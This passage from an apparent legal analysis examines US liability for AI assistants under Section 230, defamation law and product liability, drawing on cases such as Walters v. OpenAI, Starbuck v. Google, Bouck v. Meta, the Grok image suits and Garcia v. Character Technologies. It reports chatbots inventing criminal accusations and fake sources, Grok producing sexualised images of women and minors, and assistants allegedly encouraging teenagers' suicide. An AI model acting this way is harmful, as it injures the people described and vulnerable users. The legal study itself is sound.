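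They propose to avoid that danger with subsection (c)(2). In their reading, a good-faith attempt to remove false speech should not make a developer liable if it would not otherwise be. This fits the statute's purpose but stretches its text, which protects decisions to restrict material. A person defamed by an assistant is complaining about material that the developer failed to restrict. Adam Candeub and Eugene Volokh read "otherwise objectionable" narrowly, so that it would not cover every kind of false statement. Henderson and colleagues disagree, but accept that courts might not extend (c)(2) to a model whose messages the company had crafted by hand. Their proposal therefore seems more promising as an amendment to the statute than as an argument in court.

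The more closely an AI system follows particular sources, the stronger its developer's claim to Section 230 protection, but the weaker the developer's argument that the copying is fair use under copyright law. A developer that moves from synthesis to quotation may therefore face fewer defamation suits but more copyright suits.

### What judges have said and decided

Cox and Wyden, who wrote Section 230, both told the Washington Post in March 2023 that they did not think it covered AI chatbots. A month earlier, in the Supreme Court's hearing of *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Gorsuch said that AI now generates poetry and polemics. He suggested that this went beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", activities that the statute lists in its definition of access software, and so was not protected. These views carry some weight but do not settle the question. Courts interpret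 the words Congress enacted, whatever Cox and Wyden said decades later. Gorsuch was putting an assumption to a lawyer during argument, and the Court decided *Gonzalez* without ruling on Section 230.

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a platform that selected content but did not write it. TikTok's algorithm had shown a ten-year-old girl a video of the "Blackout Challenge", which encouraged viewers to choke themselves, and she died attempting it. A trial judge ruled in 2022 that Section 230 barred her mother's suit. The Third Circuit revived most of it, relying on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision that treated some selection of content as a platform's own expression. If recommending a user's video is TikTok's own speech, a sentence written by TikTok's software would even more clearly be TikTok's speech.

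Courts in California have not followed the Third Circuit on recommendations. On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal district court in Northern California ruled in two lawsuits against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that came close to a controlled comparison. Both concerned scammers who used ads on Meta's platforms to lure people into buying Chinese penny stocks, and who inflated the stocks' prices before selling their own shares. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, quotes both rulings at length.

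In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements that falsely showed them endorsing the investments. Seeborg dismissed the case, reasoning that the scammers alone had chosen to use the plaintiffs' likenesses and invent the endorsements, and that Meta's tools for distributing advertisements were content-neutral.

In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta had helped to write scammers' advertisements. Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool uses generative AI to expand on an advertiser's message. If the advertiser promises astronomical weekly returns, the tool produces a series of advertisements that promote that promise with new wording and images. Judge Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced this language without the scammers' "inspiration", but concluded that "that language is still the creation of Meta" and refused to dismiss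 the case under Section 230.

Goldman, a law professor, suggests that *Bouck* can be read to mean that Section 230 hardly applies to anything new a generative model writes. The ruling is a limited precedent, because Seeborg had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true and other judges are free to disagree with him. Still, his reasoning would apply more strongly to the false story about Senator Blackburn, because the person who asked Gemma about her supplied only a question, whereas the scammers in *Bouck* supplied the fraudulent promise.

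Seeborg was also unpersuaded by Meta's argument that no human had reviewed the advertisements. He wrote that Meta had chosen to have software screen them and could not claim ignorance on that basis. Goldman complains that the judge gave too little attention to the question of when a machine "knows" something. That question could decide many claims against AI developers, since some kinds of liability require proof that the defendant knew what it was publishing.

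The *Bouck* plaintiffs' success lasted less than three months. Meta then argued that if it had helped write the advertisements, the suit was really about its own false statements in connection with the sale of securities. A 1998 federal statute bars most state-law class actions of that kind. Seeborg agreed and dismissed the case on June 11. In July another judge in the same district dismissed two similar suits for the same reason. The dismissals did not undo the March ruling on Section 230, but they show, as *Roommates.com* did, that a plaintiff who gets past that statute may gain little.

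### A defence that does not prevent a trial

On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit made it harder for a company to end a case early. The case combined thousands of lawsuits alleging that Meta's platforms encourage addictive behaviour and fail to protect children. The trial judge had found that Section 230 blocked only some of the claims, and Meta wanted to immediately appeal the part of the ruling it had lost.

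American courts normally allow one appeal, after the final judgment. They make an exception for certain rights not to stand trial, such as government officials' immunity from some suits, because a trial would destroy the right before an appeal court could uphold it. Meta argued that Section 230 gave it such a right, citing the statute's statement that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law.

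Judge Nguyen read that sentence as a rule about which law prevails when state law conflicts with the statute. She wrote that Congress says so explicitly when it wants to protect someone from being sued, and she gave examples from other statutes. Section 230 is therefore a defence to liability, and the company can raise it on appeal after the trial. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

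In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), Mike Masnick attacks the ruling. He argues that Section 230 protects speech chiefly by ending weak cases early, and that if it stops doing that, many websites will delete whatever might get them sued. He quotes the court's warning in *Roommates.com* that websites could otherwise "face death by ten thousand duck-bites". On the other side, the privacy group EPIC explains that if a company could appeal each ruling as it came, it could prolong a case indefinitely and make it far more expensive for the people suing.

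Under the ruling, a trial judge can still dismiss a case at the outset, as Seeborg did in *Suddeth*. A judge may also permit an early appeal, although the judge in Meta's case refused its request for one over an earlier ruling. The companies most at risk are those whose protection depends on disputed facts, and they will often include AI developers. The complaint alone may not show whether a model copied a claim from a source or invented it, so the parties may have to exchange documents about training and retrieval before a judge can decide.

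### Grok's images

The lawsuits over Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, raise the same issue for images. In December 2025 X opened Grok's image tools to all its users. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026), people posted instructions such as "Remove her clothes" under other users' photographs, and Grok publicly replied with the altered images. The plaintiffs' lawyers say there were hundreds of thousands of these images, which showed minors as well as women, and that they grew more explicit over time. On January 8 xAI limited the feature.

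Suits followed within days. In one, Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, says Grok altered photographs of her, including some from her childhood, and that xAI failed to take the images down when she asked (Bloomberg Law, *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026). A proposed class action in California began later in January. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March, and Miller thought their case could test the boundaries of Section 230 (*US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors*, 2026).

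In the usual case, a user edits a photograph and uploads it, and the platform hosting it is protected from most civil claims because the picture is the user's. With Grok, the original photograph came from the person in it and the instruction came from another user, but Grok generated the nudity that makes the image unlawful. Under the reasoning in *Roommates.com* and *Bouck*, that looks like a material contribution. One plaintiff in the California class action alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a minor, which were never shared on X. Her claim can't be about hosting, so it depends entirely on who created the images.

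xAI's best answer is that the user chose the unlawful result. It has gone some way towards that position in a suit of its own. As Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports, the company sued a South Carolina man in July for allegedly using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. But blaming the user would not be enough to protect xAI under Section 230. The users of Roommates.com also chose their own answers, and the website was still partly responsible.

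The rulings reported so far in the California class action do not address Section 230. The judge let the plaintiffs use pseudonyms and, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, refused to pause the case or move it to Texas.

Virginia and Oregon relied instead on consumer protection law when they sued Musk's companies on November 23, 2026. Both states accuse the companies of misleading the public about Grok's safeguards, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). Oregon also argues that offering the tool with such weak safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. The companies reply that users deliberately got around the safeguards. A company's promises about its product are its own words, so Section 230 seems fairly unlikely to block the claims about misleading assurances, whoever created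 the images. Such claims also give a developer a reason to promise less, which would not make its model any safer.

### The case for immunity

Supporters of immunity can argue that a model adds little of its own, because the user supplies the request, the training text supplies the material, and software combines them. Henderson and colleagues cite the lawyer Jess Miers, who argued in 2023 that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT and similar tools. Miers takes a broad view of how much a model derives from other people's content.

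The strength of this argument depends on the request. If a user pastes in his own false accusation against a neighbour and asks the assistant to correct the grammar, he has supplied everything that makes the text defamatory. The developer should be protected, just as a website that fixed the spelling would be. If a second user asks for a story in which the neighbour robs a bank, then passes it off as true, a court could reasonably go either way, because the model added the details that make his accusation believable. If a third user asks only what the neighbour is known for, and the assistant answers that he robbed a bank, the user has contributed nothing unlawful.

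The training text does little to help the developer in that last case, because it may not contain the accusation. Masnick defends Section 230 by arguing that it puts liability on whoever broke the law and leaves injured people free to sue that person. When a model invents an accusation, there is no such person, so immunity would leave the neighbour with nobody to sue.

The argument from the cost of lawsuits is stronger, because it applies even to developers that have done nothing wrong. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which earns one cent per answer, is sued over one answer in ten million and would eventually win each suit. If a judge dismisses the suit at once and the defence costs $50,000, the average cost is half a cent per answer, and the developer answers. If the suit goes to trial and the defence costs $1 million, the average cost is ten cents, and the developer refuses.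 These figures are invented, but they show how a change in procedure can cause refusals without changing what the law ultimately allows.

The burden of defending lawsuits falls hardest on small companies. Writing about the August ruling for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Sophia Cope observes in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that Meta can afford to defend itself, but the same burden falls on every service that hosts other people's speech. Her argument applies only partly to small AI developers. If Henderson and colleagues are right about hosting, a small company that merely offers a model trained by someone else may already be protected. A small company that trains its own model can injure people just as a large one can, and may be less able to compensate them. The worry about legal costs is a good reason for quick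 ways to dispose of weak claims. Henderson and colleagues suggest one that would stop short of immunity, a safe harbour for developers that follow recognised practices for reducing false speech.

Some members of Congress want to settle the matter by excluding AI from Section 230. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which lapsed without becoming law. Henderson and colleagues say the bill's existence suggests that AI might otherwise be protected. This inference is weak, because legislators often propose laws to remove doubt.

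The greater difficulty is drafting a bill with the right scope. The 2023 bill would have removed most of the protection when the conduct behind a claim involved a service using or providing generative AI. A social network that used a model only to translate users' posts might have lost its protection for accurately translating a libelous one. Henderson and colleagues worry more generally that a blanket denial of protection could spread to other technologies that depend on Section 230. A narrower bill could deny protection only to the material a model adds, but that would come close to what *Roommates.com* already requires.

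### What each answer would reward

With full immunity, most civil law would give a developer no reason to prefer quotation to synthesis or to pay for more accurate training. Customers might still demand accuracy in answers they use themselves, such as a recipe or a piece of code, but they have less reason to pay for accuracy about a stranger. Full immunity would at least let a developer tune its model heavily without fearing that its safety training could be used against it.

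Partial immunity would give developers a reason to favour whatever kind of answer the courts protected. If protection depended on where the words came from, developers would have a reason to quote more and summarise less, especially on risky subjects such as crime. Users could trace answers to a source, but they would lose explanations that no single source contains, and answers drawn from a false source would still be false. If courts instead treated a company's own tuning as a sign of authorship, developers would have a reason to tune lightly, or to rely on users' ratings instead of paid experts. That would be the worst outcome for safety, and the material contribution test doesn't require courts to treat tuning this way.

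If Section 230 gave no immunity for a model's answers, a developer would lose no protection by tuning the model heavily. Whether it trained the model to be accurate or simply to refuse would depend on the liability rule that applied and on whether the developer could prove it had taken care. Quoting sources would still help avoid errors, but the developer could no longer rely on it for immunity.

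Uncertainty about which of these rules applies encourages settlement. After the August ruling, a developer that fails to get a case dismissed in the Ninth Circuit must usually litigate the rest of the case before it can appeal. If that would cost another $1 million, settling for $400,000 saves money even when the developer is sure it would win. A large company may fight anyway to discourage the next plaintiff, but a small one can rarely afford to.

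## Publisher liability: false statements about real people in US courts

OpenAI asked a Georgia court for judgment in a libel case in 2024, and Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss one in 2025. Each argued that the plaintiff could not establish defamation, and neither relied on Section 230. Courts developed defamation law for people who know what they mean by the sentences they write, and several of its requirements are awkward to apply to a model.

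### What the plaintiff has to prove

States word the test for defamation differently, but a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about him, communicated it to someone else, was at fault in doing so, and caused him harm.

Courts decide whether words state a fact by asking how a reasonable reader would take them, so satire and obvious fiction are safe. Because the test concerns the reader, it doesn't matter that a model has no beliefs. It is difficult to decide who the reasonable reader is, since someone who has seen an assistant make things up may check an accusation, while someone who has used it only for recipes may believe it. Falsity is often easier to prove than in a newspaper case, because a model may have invented the entire lawsuit it describes, including the case number.

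The statement must also be about the plaintiff. A reporter who names someone has a particular person in mind, but a model can attach one man's record to another man's name. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google over AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his complaint alleges that one summary described him as serving life without parole and cited Wikipedia, though the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. It alleges that another described him as serving life for murdering three women. Keene befriended a suspected serial killer in prison for the FBI, so the system may have merged the two men. Such a mix-up would not help Google much as a defense, because readers who search for Keene's name will think the summary is about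 him.

Legally, a statement is published once one person other than the plaintiff reads it. Courts presume that somebody read a newspaper article. But an assistant's answer may appear only once, and if the plaintiff typed the question himself, nobody else has seen it. He then has to find another person who received the accusation, and often only the developer has the records that would identify such a person.

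Fault is the hardest element to apply. A model has no state of mind, so the plaintiff must prove fault by the people who run it. Because none of them read the sentence before it appeared, the plaintiff has to show that an earlier decision, such as releasing the model, leaving out a check or ignoring a complaint, was at least careless.

Many states presume harm when a statement accuses someone of a crime or of dishonesty in their work. Otherwise the plaintiff needs evidence of harm, which can be hard to find. A false answer may do no damage if the user is sceptical, but if the user is a customer, the plaintiff may lose a contract without ever knowing it.

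### Public figures and private persons

How much fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a public official must prove actual malice to win a defamation case over official conduct, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court later extended the rule to public figures. Both groups must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in ordinary civil cases. The Court worried that critics of the powerful would otherwise stay silent for fear of getting a detail wrong.

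In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court explained that private persons need to prove less because they have less access to the press to answer a false accusation, and most have done nothing to invite public attention. States may therefore let them recover by proving negligence, but may not impose liability without fault. On matters of public concern, even a private person must prove actual malice to recover presumed or punitive damages.

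These reasons apply unevenly to AI assistants. A senator can respond to a newspaper story at a press conference, but not to statements made in thousands of private conversations she doesn't know about, so her access to the press is a weaker reason for making her prove more. The concern that liability will discourage speech seems at least as strong as in 1964, because a developer loses little by withholding an answer.

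### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The first American ruling on the merits of such a claim concerned Mark Walters, a radio host who calls himself "the loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights". OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the company's detailed account of what happened.

On May 3, 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State. Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun-rights news site and sat on the foundation's board, pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then opened a new conversation, gave ChatGPT the complaint's web address instead, and asked for a list of the accusations.

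Riehl's version of ChatGPT had no internet access, and it first replied that it could not retrieve documents. He entered the address again. This time ChatGPT summarized a different case, in which an unnamed treasurer of the foundation had embezzled money. Riehl asked "can you read this" and gave the address a third time. ChatGPT answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters. Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. According to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025), ChatGPT then supplied the complete text of a complaint that did not exist.

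Riehl had seen the warning in OpenAI's terms of use that output might not accurately reflect real people, places or facts, and that users should check it. A similar warning appeared directly below the text box throughout the conversation, and he had seen that too. He had also used ChatGPT for months and had received "flat-out fictional" answers before.

Riehl had the real complaint in front of him and had been a friend of Walters for more than a decade. He testified that he knew at once the answer was wrong. But according to a footnote in OpenAI's brief, he suspected at one point that ChatGPT had found some other, unpublished lawsuit against Walters. He searched the web, discovered that the case number belonged to an unrelated case, and called the head of the foundation, who told him the story was made up. All this took about 90 minutes. Riehl published nothing, and when he and Walters retyped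 the same prompts the next day, they could not reproduce the accusation.

Walters sued a month later without first asking OpenAI for a correction. Judge Tracie Cason let the case proceed in January 2024 without giving detailed reasons, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*. On May 19, 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Tedone (2026) counts three reasons in the ruling, each enough on its own to defeat the claim.

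One ground was that the answer had no defamatory meaning. Riehl had not believed it, and Cason found that a reasonable reader in his position, with his experience and the warnings he had received, would not have taken it as fact without checking.

Cason also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Goldman's post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, which quotes the order at length, shows that Walters offered little evidence of negligence. Walters did not say what procedures a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have followed. He argued that OpenAI was careless to release a product it knew would invent things. Cason replied that holding OpenAI liable on that basis would amount to strict liability. Walters also had not shown actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce such errors, and Walters did not try to rebut it.

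Walters had argued that he did not need to prove actual malice. Georgia law treats most well-known people as public figures only in the controversies they join, so a court has to identify the controversy, the person's part in it, and whether the statement concerned that part. OpenAI described the controversy as the advocacy of gun-rights groups. Walters replied that the accusation was about embezzlement, that there was no public debate about embezzlement at the foundation, and that a defendant cannot turn someone into a public figure by inventing a scandal. Cason ruled against him on this point, but his argument is a serious one because the false claims a model makes up often have nothing to do with what made a person known. If other courts follow her, activists and broadcasters will have to prove actual malice even about fabrications that have little to do with their public work.

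The remaining reason was that Walters could not recover damages. He conceded that the answer had done him no harm, and he had told friends about the "massive publicity" his lawsuit brought. Georgia's retraction statute barred punitive damages because he had never asked for a correction.

A Georgia trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and this plaintiff's case was unusually weak because the only person who read the accusation was a friend who knew it was false. The decision is therefore of little help in predicting how a court would treat a case in which a stranger reads an accusation, believes it and acts on it.

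### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, says he spent almost two years telling Google about false answers before he sued. The facts below come from Judge Adams's (2026) opinion in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage of the case, the judge had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true.

In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Bard was linking him to a notorious white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee began corresponding with him the same day. He complained on X again in February 2024. Two days later the employee emailed him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. His lawsuit also relies on two written notices that reached Google's legal department, dated July 31 and August 12, 2025.

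The suit lists 22 outputs, all produced between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They include false statements that Starbuck had sexually assaulted several women, been accused of raping a minor, taken part in the January 6 Capitol riot, and shot a man in the leg. One describes abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist. Starbuck says the sources given for these claims were also invented. Google does not contend that any of the 22 statements are true.

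Google argued that Starbuck had not shown publication, because he had not said who received the outputs or in what circumstances. Starbuck had alleged in general terms that his children and colleagues received the statements. He also described two unnamed people who had approached him, one to ask about the assault allegations and another who believed he had been at the Capitol. Finally, he alleged that Google's own chatbot had output a figure of 2,843,917 for the number of users who received its false statements about him.

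Google pointed out that Starbuck wanted the court to disbelieve the chatbot about everything except this figure. Adams acknowledged that Starbuck might have difficulty proving publication later, but held that it was possible that the system tracks its users and had reported the number correctly. The figure is close to worthless as evidence because a model can make up a seven-digit number as easily as a wrong birthday, and a chatbot does not ordinarily have access to other people's conversations. Google's logs could establish the true number if they still exist, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

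Google also relied on *Walters*. Adams replied that the Georgia judge had ruled only after seeing the evidence, including the warnings Riehl had received. The text of Google's warnings was not in the record, and Adams declined to assume what they said or who had seen them. Delaware law also does not require a plaintiff to prove that the reader believed the statement, only that the reader would understand it as defamatory.

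The parties agreed that Starbuck must prove actual malice. Google argued that its warnings ruled out any such intent and that the complaint did not describe the contents of the two legal notices. Adams held that the notices might have identified the same 22 accusations and reached the people responsible for the system, who might then have done nothing. Adams also left open the theory that Google had engineered the model to defame Starbuck, though Starbuck's source for this was again the chatbot. The notices are much better evidence because people at Google did receive them, whatever their contents, while the chatbot may also have invented its account of its own design.

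Finally, Google argued that the case fell under Tennessee law, which does not presume harm, and that Starbuck had not alleged any. Adams found that emotional distress is sufficient harm in Tennessee and that Starbuck had described fearing attacks on himself and his family.

The motion therefore failed completely, but under a standard that is very lenient to plaintiffs. In Delaware, a claim survives if the plaintiff could possibly succeed, while federal courts require the claim to be plausible. Google assumed, for the purposes of the motion, that AI output "can be defamatory", and Adams took no position on that question. The court also has not decided whether Google's warnings protect the company or whether a complaint to its legal department counts as knowledge by the company. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that the two unnamed people would eventually have to be named and questioned.

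### Settlements, pending suits and damages

Starbuck had sued Meta in April 2025 because its assistant had also said he was at the Capitol riot. They settled that August, and Meta took him on as an adviser on political bias and errors in its AI. Neither side disclosed whether Meta had paid him. The settlement set no precedent, but it gave someone with a large audience some influence over a model that millions of people use.

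Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has more direct evidence of harm than Walters had. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers told the company they had cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. No government had ever sued it. If a court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company will have to prove only negligence to recover its actual losses.

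Most of the reported dispute so far has been over whether the case belongs in state or federal court. Wolf River sent its complaint in March 2025 with a letter claiming $24.7 million in losses for 2024, and Google later moved the case to federal court. The letter mattered because a defendant has only a limited time to move a case, and a federal judge ruled in January 2026 that Google had acted too late (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The case returned to state court, which does not appear to have ruled on the defamation claim.

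In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Illinois let part of Keene's suit proceed. In October, Keene filed an amended complaint alleging that the false summaries had continued until late September, long after he told Google about them. As in Starbuck's case, the repeated complaints to the company may matter more than the original error.

No US court appears to have awarded damages for defamation by an AI assistant as of early December 2026. Developers' losses have therefore consisted of legal fees, settlements and bad publicity. OpenAI won against Walters, but the case took two years and, by Goldman's count, at least six lawyers from three firms.

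### Warnings and hedged wording

*Walters* gives developers an obvious reason to display warnings, and Google has tried to build on the ruling. In January 2026 it told a federal judge in Chicago, apparently in Keene's case, that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, given their disclaimers (reported by Mealey's in *Google* (2026)). The argument is odd because Google shows these summaries to people looking for facts. Goldman observes that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, there is little left to litigate. *Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026) reports that a Munich court has refused to accept warnings and source links as a defence, and that Google said it would appeal.

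Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but…". The comparison is a good one, because defamation law has never let people escape liability merely by calling an accusation a rumour, since listeners may believe it anyway. OpenAI's brief does cite one case in which hedging such as "we believe" protected the speaker, and another in which a general disclaimer about the accuracy of any information reported did. But readers can't tell which answers are wrong from a notice that appears under every answer.

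A general warning may therefore reduce liability much more than it reduces harm. In the earlier example, each false statement did $20 of harm. Suppose a warning leads one reader in ten to disregard the accusation, reducing the average harm to $18. If courts treat the warning as a complete defence, the developer's expected loss falls to zero. It then has no legal reason to run a check that costs 0.2 cents per answer, even where the check would prevent 8.1 cents of harm.

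Warnings still help, because an assistant that makes users more careful protects the people they ask about, and Riehl did check. A more specific warning would probably protect them better. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes a passage in which Cason also relied on ChatGPT's reply that it could not open the link. There ChatGPT had told Riehl exactly what was wrong, and the harm came from the answers that followed. If courts gave weight to this kind of caution and little to standing notices, developers would have a reason to train models to express doubt where they are likely to be wrong. Otherwise, the easiest option for developers is to have the model hedge everything, including true statements.

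### A negligence standard for design

Walters lost on negligence partly because he challenged the decision to release ChatGPT at all. A plaintiff would have a better claim if he identified a precaution that the developer left out. In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), law professor Eugene Volokh suggests using software to check whether the quotations in an answer exist before the user sees them. The same check could cover court cases and news articles. Searching for the case number was enough to show that ChatGPT had invented the lawsuit, and similar checks might have caught some of the sources Starbuck says were fabricated.

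Such a standard would reward developers for keeping good records as well as for producing more accurate answers. OpenAI won on fault because it could describe its efforts and the plaintiff had no expert to dispute them. But the evidence may be little more than well-written documentation. Goldman warns that *Walters* in effect lets a company as large as OpenAI set the industry standard by which courts then judge it, while smaller developers may struggle to keep up.

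Negligence law partly addresses this problem. In 1932 Learned Hand, the judge behind the formula described earlier, held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few of their competitors carried them. He reasoned that a whole industry may fall behind what reasonable care requires. Georgia's test for publishers is less helpful to plaintiffs because it is based on the skill that "members of its profession" normally exercise. A plaintiff there would have to find another developer that does better, or persuade a court to look beyond common practice.

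Two objections are harder to answer. Proving what a developer could have done differently requires experts and internal documents, which few private individuals can afford over one false answer. The Constitution also bars public figures from recovering for negligence, so the standard would not help Starbuck or Senator Blackburn unless they could show that the developer knew of the error or suspected it.

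### Liability after notice

Volokh's main proposal could help public figures too. A developer knows about a particular false accusation once someone reports that its model is producing it. If the developer then takes no reasonable steps to stop the accusation and the model repeats it, a court could find actual malice. Volokh presents this as an application of existing libel law, so it would not need new legislation. The developer could screen the model's finished answers instead of retraining it.

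The proposal rewards developers that run a working complaints channel. It also deals with the problem of fault, since a complaint gives a named employee knowledge of a specific sentence. A developer can often judge complaints more easily than a message board can, because the developer may only need to check whether a cited lawsuit exists, while the board must decide whether a stranger's accusation is true.

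However, a complaint comes too late to keep the first readers from seeing a false statement, and many victims will never know to complain. Notice also works badly when the accusations keep changing. Starbuck complained in 2023 about being linked to a white supremacist. The outputs in his suit contain accusations against him of rape, stalking and a shooting. If his notices covered only the accusations he had already seen, they would not cover the next false one. If one complaint obliged Google to prevent any false accusation against him, Google would have to monitor everything its models generate about him. The easiest way to comply would be to block his name or, as with Gemma, withdraw the model.

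False complaints are as much a danger with AI assistants as on message boards, since someone with a real conviction can claim that the assistant invented it. Requiring complainants to supply the exact output and some evidence that it is false would help, though it can be difficult to prove that something never happened. Public records would settle many disputes over convictions and lawsuits, but few over accusations of private misconduct.

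### Whether it pays not to look

Actual malice depends on what people at the company knew, so a developer can be better off not testing its model. Suppose one developer asks its model about 10,000 living people and finds false accusations against 300 of them. It now has records showing that it knew about those 300, while a competitor that never ran the test has no such records. The Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that failing to investigate is not in itself reckless, and that the defendant must have had serious doubts about the truth. It added in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) that deliberately avoiding the truth can count as recklessness, but a plaintiff would have to prove that this was why the competitor ran no test.

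No public evidence shows that a developer has avoided testing for this reason, and *Walters* points partly the other way, since OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors helped it win. The incentive to avoid testing is probably narrower than it first appears. General measurements of how often a model invents things do not show that anyone knew a particular statement was false, and a developer that finds a false accusation and makes a serious attempt to stop it is not reckless. A developer is exposed when it finds a specific error and leaves it in place, perhaps because every fix it has tried also blocks true answers.

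Under a negligence standard, a developer could be careless for failing to run an affordable audit. Running one would therefore help it defend itself against a private person, such as a solar contractor's owner, but could also give a senator evidence for her case.

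## Product liability and negligence: claims about design instead of words

Defamation law protects people whom an assistant describes falsely, but not users whom the assistant harms directly, such as by giving bad medical advice or encouraging suicide. These users and their families can sue for negligence or product liability. They usually complain about how the company built the assistant, for example that it remembered a child's private troubles, spoke like a devoted friend, never checked the child's age, or kept talking after the child mentioned suicide. Plaintiffs who argue this way do not have to prove who wrote the harmful sentence, and they have a better reply if the company invokes Section 230 or free speech.

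### Defects, warnings and care

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. A plaintiff can win by showing that a design was defective, even if the maker was careful. Under the California Supreme Court's *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, the plaintiff must show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states require the plaintiff to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. For an assistant, this might be a version that does not retain personal disclosures, or one that stops playing a fictional character when a user mentions suicide. Weighing a design against its alternatives resembles Hand's cost comparison for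 negligence, so strict liability for design is closer to negligence than its name suggests.

A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning. The plaintiff generally has to show that the company knew or could have known of the danger, and that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide in April 2026 after conversations with ChatGPT. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), Habib believes that his son would not have touched ChatGPT had he known of a risk. A father's belief is weak evidence of what a teenager would have done. Habib might more easily show that a warning to parents would have mattered, because he also said that the family had not worried about ChatGPT.

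Negligence concerns the company's conduct, so the plaintiff does not have to prove that the assistant is a product. But the plaintiff must show that the company owed the injured person a duty of care. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist, partly because liability could deter people from seeking help. An AI company can argue that similar reasoning applies to its assistant. Families can reply that the assistant encouraged suicide as well as failing to refer the user for help, and that the church was not selling a product built to keep people talking.

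Product liability is much less useful to plaintiffs if a court treats an assistant's answers as information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It accepted other courts' treatment of aeronautical charts as products, reasoning that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass.

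An assistant resembles both the book and the chart. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor who says ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. His complaint about the advice looks like the mushroom case. By contrast, a complaint that an app never checked a child's age has little to do with the content of any answer. A humanlike persona is harder to classify because the developer designs it but users experience it only through words.

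### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its founders and Google. In her Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) criticized design choices such as a memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

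On May 21, 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. Futurism reports that she allowed the product liability claims but dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She treated the app as a product only where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. This distinction preserves the rule about books while allowing claims about design features such as age checks.

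The developers had also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", as quoted by the Free Speech Center. *Judge* (Mealey's, 2025) reported that the outputs "are not protected speech", which goes further than her ruling. Conway also let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", so the First Amendment could still have limited the claims later.

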